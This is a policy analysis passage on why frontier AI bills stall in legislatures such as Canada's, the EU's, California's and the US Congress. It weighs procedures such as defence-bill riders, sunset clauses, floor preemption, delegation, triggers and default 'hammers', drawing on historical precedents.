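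Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The governing Liberals lacked a majority and needed another party's votes. ChatGPT appeared five months after the bill, and in the autumn of 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems. A committee was still examining the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025, which ended all unfinished bills. Evan Solomon, who became minister for AI that May, said the government would not simply bring the old bill back.

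Canada and the EU experienced the same shock when their bills were at a similar stage, and legislators in both places responded by widening them. The EU finished before its elections, but Canada ran out of time. Whether widening a bill after a shock stops it from passing therefore depends on how much time is left.

### How far the comparison goes

The British case shows that having few veto points is not enough to produce a law, and the South Korean case shows that a divided government can still pass a mild one. Neither refutes veto-player theory, which predicts how hard it is to change policy, not whether a government wants to. California supports the theory, because one person's veto delayed the law by a year and removed many of its duties.

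The EU's law was the strictest and took the longest to pass. This may be because companies and governments fight harder over stronger duties, but the EU is a single case, and its law may also have taken longer because it covered far more than frontier models.

A more useful difference for Congress may be that the EU and California had little existing law to displace. The AI Act mostly replaces national rules with common ones, but few member states had AI laws to defend in 2021. SB 53 overrides any city or county rules on frontier models, and this appears in the committee's analysis only as one item in a long list of amendments. Congress is trying to override states that already have frontier AI laws and officials who want to keep them.

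Five of the eight legislatures have enacted a law and three have not, so even a characteristic that perfectly separated the two groups would prove little about why they differ. There are 56 ways to choose three legislatures out of eight, so a characteristic that three of them share by chance has a 1 in 56 chance of matching the three without a law. Someone who tried ten unrelated characteristics would have about a 17% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The true risk is higher because the three American states influenced one another.

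### From enactment to application

Companies do not have to change anything until a law's duties apply, and that can take longer than passing the law:

| Law | Months from introduction to enactment | Months from enactment until duties apply |
|---|---:|---:|
| EU, general-purpose models | 38 | 14 |
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems | 38 | 42 |
| South Korea | About 8 | 12, and at least 12 more before any fines |
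| California | 9 | 3 |
| New York | 9 | 12 |

The EU postponed its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. They will now begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them, unless legislators postpone them again. More than half of that period falls after enactment, so counting only the time to enactment would miss most of the delay.

A long gap between a law's passage and its start date also gives opponents another chance to change it. In Colorado, for example, legislators postponed the 2024 AI law and then replaced it before its original duties took effect.

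## Which procedures can shorten the delay

An approaching deadline helped the EU to amend its AI Act in only eight months. Congress can also use deadlines, along with several other procedures, each suited to a different cause of delay. A sunset clause, for example, may win over a senator who fears being stuck with a bad law, but it is unlikely to persuade one who wants no law. Legislators who hurry also have less time to find a bill's mistakes.

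### Deadlines and bills that must pass

A deadline speeds up bargaining only if missing it hurts the people who can block an agreement. Every unfinished bill in Congress lapses on 3 January 2027, so opponents of the FRONTIER Act have a reason to wait.

Opponents of a measure face more pressure when it is attached to the annual defence bill as a rider. Suppose a senator values the rider at −3 and the rest of the bill at +10. She would vote against the rider alone but for the two together. A rider also suits a member who likes the measure but fears a primary challenge over it, because he never has to vote on it separately.

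Attaching a rule to the defence bill as a rider changes which lawmakers are pivotal. Party leaders and committee chairs negotiate the final bill, and a few of them can keep a rider out. In 2026 both chambers' versions would have made it easier for the armed services to repair their own equipment, but Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that the House Armed Services chairman doubted that major reforms would survive.

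Limits on chip exports have gone through this process twice. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to add the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before any went to China. Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with White House support, and negotiators removed it. In 2026 three related bills got further. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval they needed on 3 December. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

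The three measures were not yet law on 4 December. Negotiators had not released the final text, and the White House could still lobby for changes. Disputes over total spending and Iran had made the defence bill itself look uncertain in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

Both attempts used the same annual bill, so the bill cannot explain why the second got further. The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive had weakened the main opponent. A frontier safety rider would face stronger resistance. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Committee chairs could also object to losing control of the subject.

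Riders can produce bad law. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman regrets voting for a 1998 defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. Congress did not let the president relax the rule until January 2013, when another defence bill became law. The essay opposes the chip measures, and its author reasonably fears repeating the mistake. But members had worked on the three bills for months, so the risk is smaller than with a clause that negotiators write in the final week.

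### Laws that expire

A sunset clause weakens the carry-over effect, because opponents of a law can end it just by blocking its renewal. In the earlier example, a party that rejected a permanent audit duty would have accepted one that lasted a year.

Sunsets also lower the stake, but that may not shorten a war of attrition. Suppose each later year counts for 10% less than the one before, so a three-year law is worth about 27% as much as a permanent one. If the two blocs expect a new law on neutral terms to follow at once, the stake shrinks but the loss from waiting doesn't, and the expected delay in the two-bloc example falls from 0.90 years to 0.24 or less. If they expect the law to lapse for good, getting it a year sooner is also worth only 27% as much, so the loss from waiting shrinks in proportion to the stake and the expected delay stays at 0.90 years.

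The June 2026 draft would have ended both the developers' duties and the freeze on state powers three years after it took effect, but the duties could have applied for a shorter time. According to *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), developers would have had a year to publish their safety plans and hire auditors. If the law had taken effect on 1 January 2027, those duties could have started as late as 1 January 2028 and would have ended on 1 January 2030. The states would have lost their powers for all three years, assuming the freeze began at once.

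Congress would also have had little evidence when deciding whether to renew the rules. The first annual report on safety incidents was due on 1 January 2028, and the reporting system might not have opened until mid-2027. The section establishing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have expired after three years too, so a lapse would have removed the office's legal basis along with the rules.

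Safety advocates may resist a sunset because the duties could expire, and state lawmakers may resist it because Congress could extend the freeze. Both fears have precedents. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban expire. In 1998 it barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access, then kept extending the bar and made it permanent in 2016. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, thinks even three years is too long, and called it "a lifetime in AI" at the panel that Keith covered.

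A sunset can also reopen an old dispute or start a new one. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Few members opposed its purpose, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, held up a long-term renewal because of a separate dispute over government and free speech. The June draft would extend the law to 2035, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

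### Floor preemption

Floor preemption leaves people who want to protect state laws with less to lose. But it gives supporters of preemption much less of what they want, so proposing it is close to asking them to concede. It can end the delay only if enough of them would prefer a federal minimum to no law.

The industry is the most likely opponent. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association headed by Matt Schruers, estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption.

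Congress could make a federal floor more attractive to developers by cutting duplicate paperwork. In the earlier example, a developer paid 10 a year under state laws alone and 12 under a federal floor. If states accepted federal incident reports and audits in place of their own, and this saved the developer 3, the developer would pay 9 and prefer the federal law to waiting. California's law already lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule.

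A federal floor, which leaves more protective state laws in force, can fail in court if it is unclear which laws qualify. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide that a state law is "more protective". Suppose a state requires reports within 24 hours but only after physical injury, while the federal rule allows 72 hours and covers every serious breach. Either rule could count as more protective. When Congress set a floor for financial privacy in 1999, it left such questions to the Federal Trade Commission. An AI bill could similarly name an office to decide, or it could list the state laws it leaves in place.

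### Dividing a package or combining its parts

Splitting a bill helps when one disputed part holds up others that most members accept. It helped the research provisions of the June draft but did not speed up the frontier safety rules.

Combining measures in one bill can change a pivotal legislator's vote. Suppose safety duties are worth +3 to Democrats and −1 to the Republicans whose votes they need, while faster permits for power plants are worth −1 to Democrats and +2 to those Republicans. Each measure fails alone, but together they are worth +2 to the Democrats and +1 to the Republicans. If Democrats then add a right to sue that is worth +2 to them and −2 to the Republicans, the package is worth −1 to the Republicans and fails.

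Congress has just passed a bargain of this kind. On 3 December President Trump signed a law that speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects and requires new data centres to pay for the extra electricity they need or generate their own. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reported that he thanked the law's Democratic sponsors by name. The law shows Trump will sign a bipartisan package that touches on AI, though this one gave him something he wanted and put no safety duties on developers. Such a package can also include concessions that some legislators oppose. Representative Jared Huffman, a California Democrat, warned that this one rolled back environmental protections.

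Members who dislike the added parts will resist, and committee chairs who would have to share a bill may too. The June draft's grants and training programmes might have attracted votes, but other parts, such as a duty to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs, could have lost them.

### Delegation to an agency

Congress can set general duties in law and let an agency write the details. This makes disputes over the bill's wording less important, but it matters more who runs the agency. The June draft would have let the Secretary of Commerce set methods for assessing catastrophic risk and decide how much a developer could change a model before needing a new report.

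Military base closures are the best American precedent for shortening such delays. Members of Congress agreed that the country had too many bases, but each wanted to keep their own, and for a decade almost no major base closed. Starting in 1988, independent commissions drew up lists of bases to close. Once the administration accepted a list, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list, which it never did in five rounds. Delegating the choice worked because members disagreed mainly about whose bases should close. It would work less well for legislators who disagree about whether frontier AI needs rules.

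Anyone who distrusts the agency will resist giving it more power. House Democrats opened an inquiry in November into the commerce secretary's decisions on Nvidia, according to Lau and colleagues, so they may hesitate to give his department more power. Callander prefers a new agency devoted to AI because AI companies would be less likely to bend it to their interests. He considers it simpler, though, for Congress to choose an existing agency in advance, which would stop companies and activists from seeking out a friendly one.

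Delegation may also just move the delay to the agency. In 1976 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to write the main rules on hazardous waste within 18 months, and the agency took more than three years.

### Duties that start when something happens

A trigger lets legislators who disagree about the facts accept the same bill. Suppose a bill allows stop orders only if a model passes a defined test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that a model will pass and that stop orders would then do 10 units of harm, so he expects to lose 0.5 units. An advocate thinks the chance is 50% and that stop orders would do 10 units of good, so she expects to gain 5. The sceptic should accept the trigger in return for any concession he values at more than 0.5 units. The trigger lowers his expected loss without requiring him to change his mind about the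 danger.

The June draft included smaller triggers. If new capabilities invalidated an auditor's earlier finding, the auditor would have had seven days to report this, and the developer would have had seven more to respond. The Center could also have ordered an extra audit after a serious incident.

The trigger has to measure the right thing. A permanent federal programme extends unemployment benefits in a state when the state's measure of unemployment is high enough. In the recession of 1990–91 it took effect in only a minority of states, partly because the measure counted only people receiving regular benefits, and Congress had to pass an emergency programme instead.

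An AI trigger could fail in the same way. The FRONTIER Act applies above set amounts of computation, revenue and spending. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin praises the spending test for sparing smaller firms. But spending measures a company's size, and a smaller firm might build something dangerous for less money. A capability test would measure danger more directly, though developers could dispute the results or choose easy tests. Advocates of precaution may resist any trigger because it might impose a duty only after the damage is done.

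### Defaults that make inaction costly

Congress amended the hazardous-waste law in 1984 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from missing more deadlines. The amendments gave the agency dates between 1986 and 1990 to set treatment standards for wastes that companies wanted to bury. Land disposal of solvents and dioxins would have been banned if the agency had missed their date, as would land disposal of any listed waste still without a standard in May 1990. People called these clauses "hammers". Companies that might have lobbied for delay now needed the agency to finish its rules.

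The agency issued the solvent and dioxin standards just before their deadline in November 1986 and met the final deadline in 1990. For two groups of waste due in 1988 and 1989, Congress had chosen a milder penalty that let companies keep using landfills under certain conditions, and the agency left many of those wastes without standards until 1990. This suggests that the severity of the penalty affected whether the agency met its deadlines, though the later wastes may also have been harder to regulate. Haste also had a drawback, since a federal appeals court struck down part of the 1990 rule two years later.

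An AI law could include a similar default by barring new state audit duties only if the Commerce Department finished the federal audit rules within 18 months. In the earlier example, a developer paid 4 a year under federal duties with full preemption and 10 under state laws. A missed deadline would cost it an extra 6 a year, so it would press the department to finish. But a default works best when both sides dislike it, and advocates who preferred the state laws would gain from a missed deadline and might sue to cause one.

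Even a hammer may not be enough to make Congress act, because Congress, unlike an agency, can change the law that imposes it. In 2011 Congress created a committee to reduce the deficit and scheduled automatic cuts to both defence and domestic programmes in case the committee failed. The committee still failed, and Congress postponed the cuts by two months, let them begin in March 2013 and later loosened them several times.

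A default can also be a ban that lasts until the legislature acts. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes barring the government from using certain AI systems for purposes such as domestic intelligence until Congress approves each deployment. A president who wanted to use such a system would have to win a vote in Congress. The proposal covers only the government's own use of AI, and the paper acknowledges that a gridlocked Congress might block useful systems.

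Anyone content with having no rules will resist a default that would impose them, and Congress needs the usual votes to enact one. A default is therefore most useful inside a mild law that can already pass, where it can keep the next stage from stalling.

### From diagnosis to procedure

| Likely cause of the delay | Procedure to try | What it changes | How it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pivot slightly prefers no rules | Combine the bill with something the pivot wants | The pivot's vote | Sponsors add parts that lose other votes |
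| Leaders won't schedule a vote, or members fear a separate one | Attach the bill to the defence bill | Who the pivot is | Negotiators remove it from the final text |
| State-law defenders hold out against full preemption | Floor preemption, with shared paperwork | Their stake | Supporters of preemption prefer no law |
| Members fear they could never repeal the law | Sunset clause | Carry-over effect | The same dispute returns at renewal |
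| Members disagree about how dangerous AI is | Trigger | The sceptics' expected loss | It measures the wrong thing or starts too late |
| Members agree on the goal but fight over details | Delegation | The stake in today's text | The agency delays or favours the industry |
| An agency may stall after a law passes | Automatic default | Cost of waiting | One side prefers the default, or Congress postpones it |
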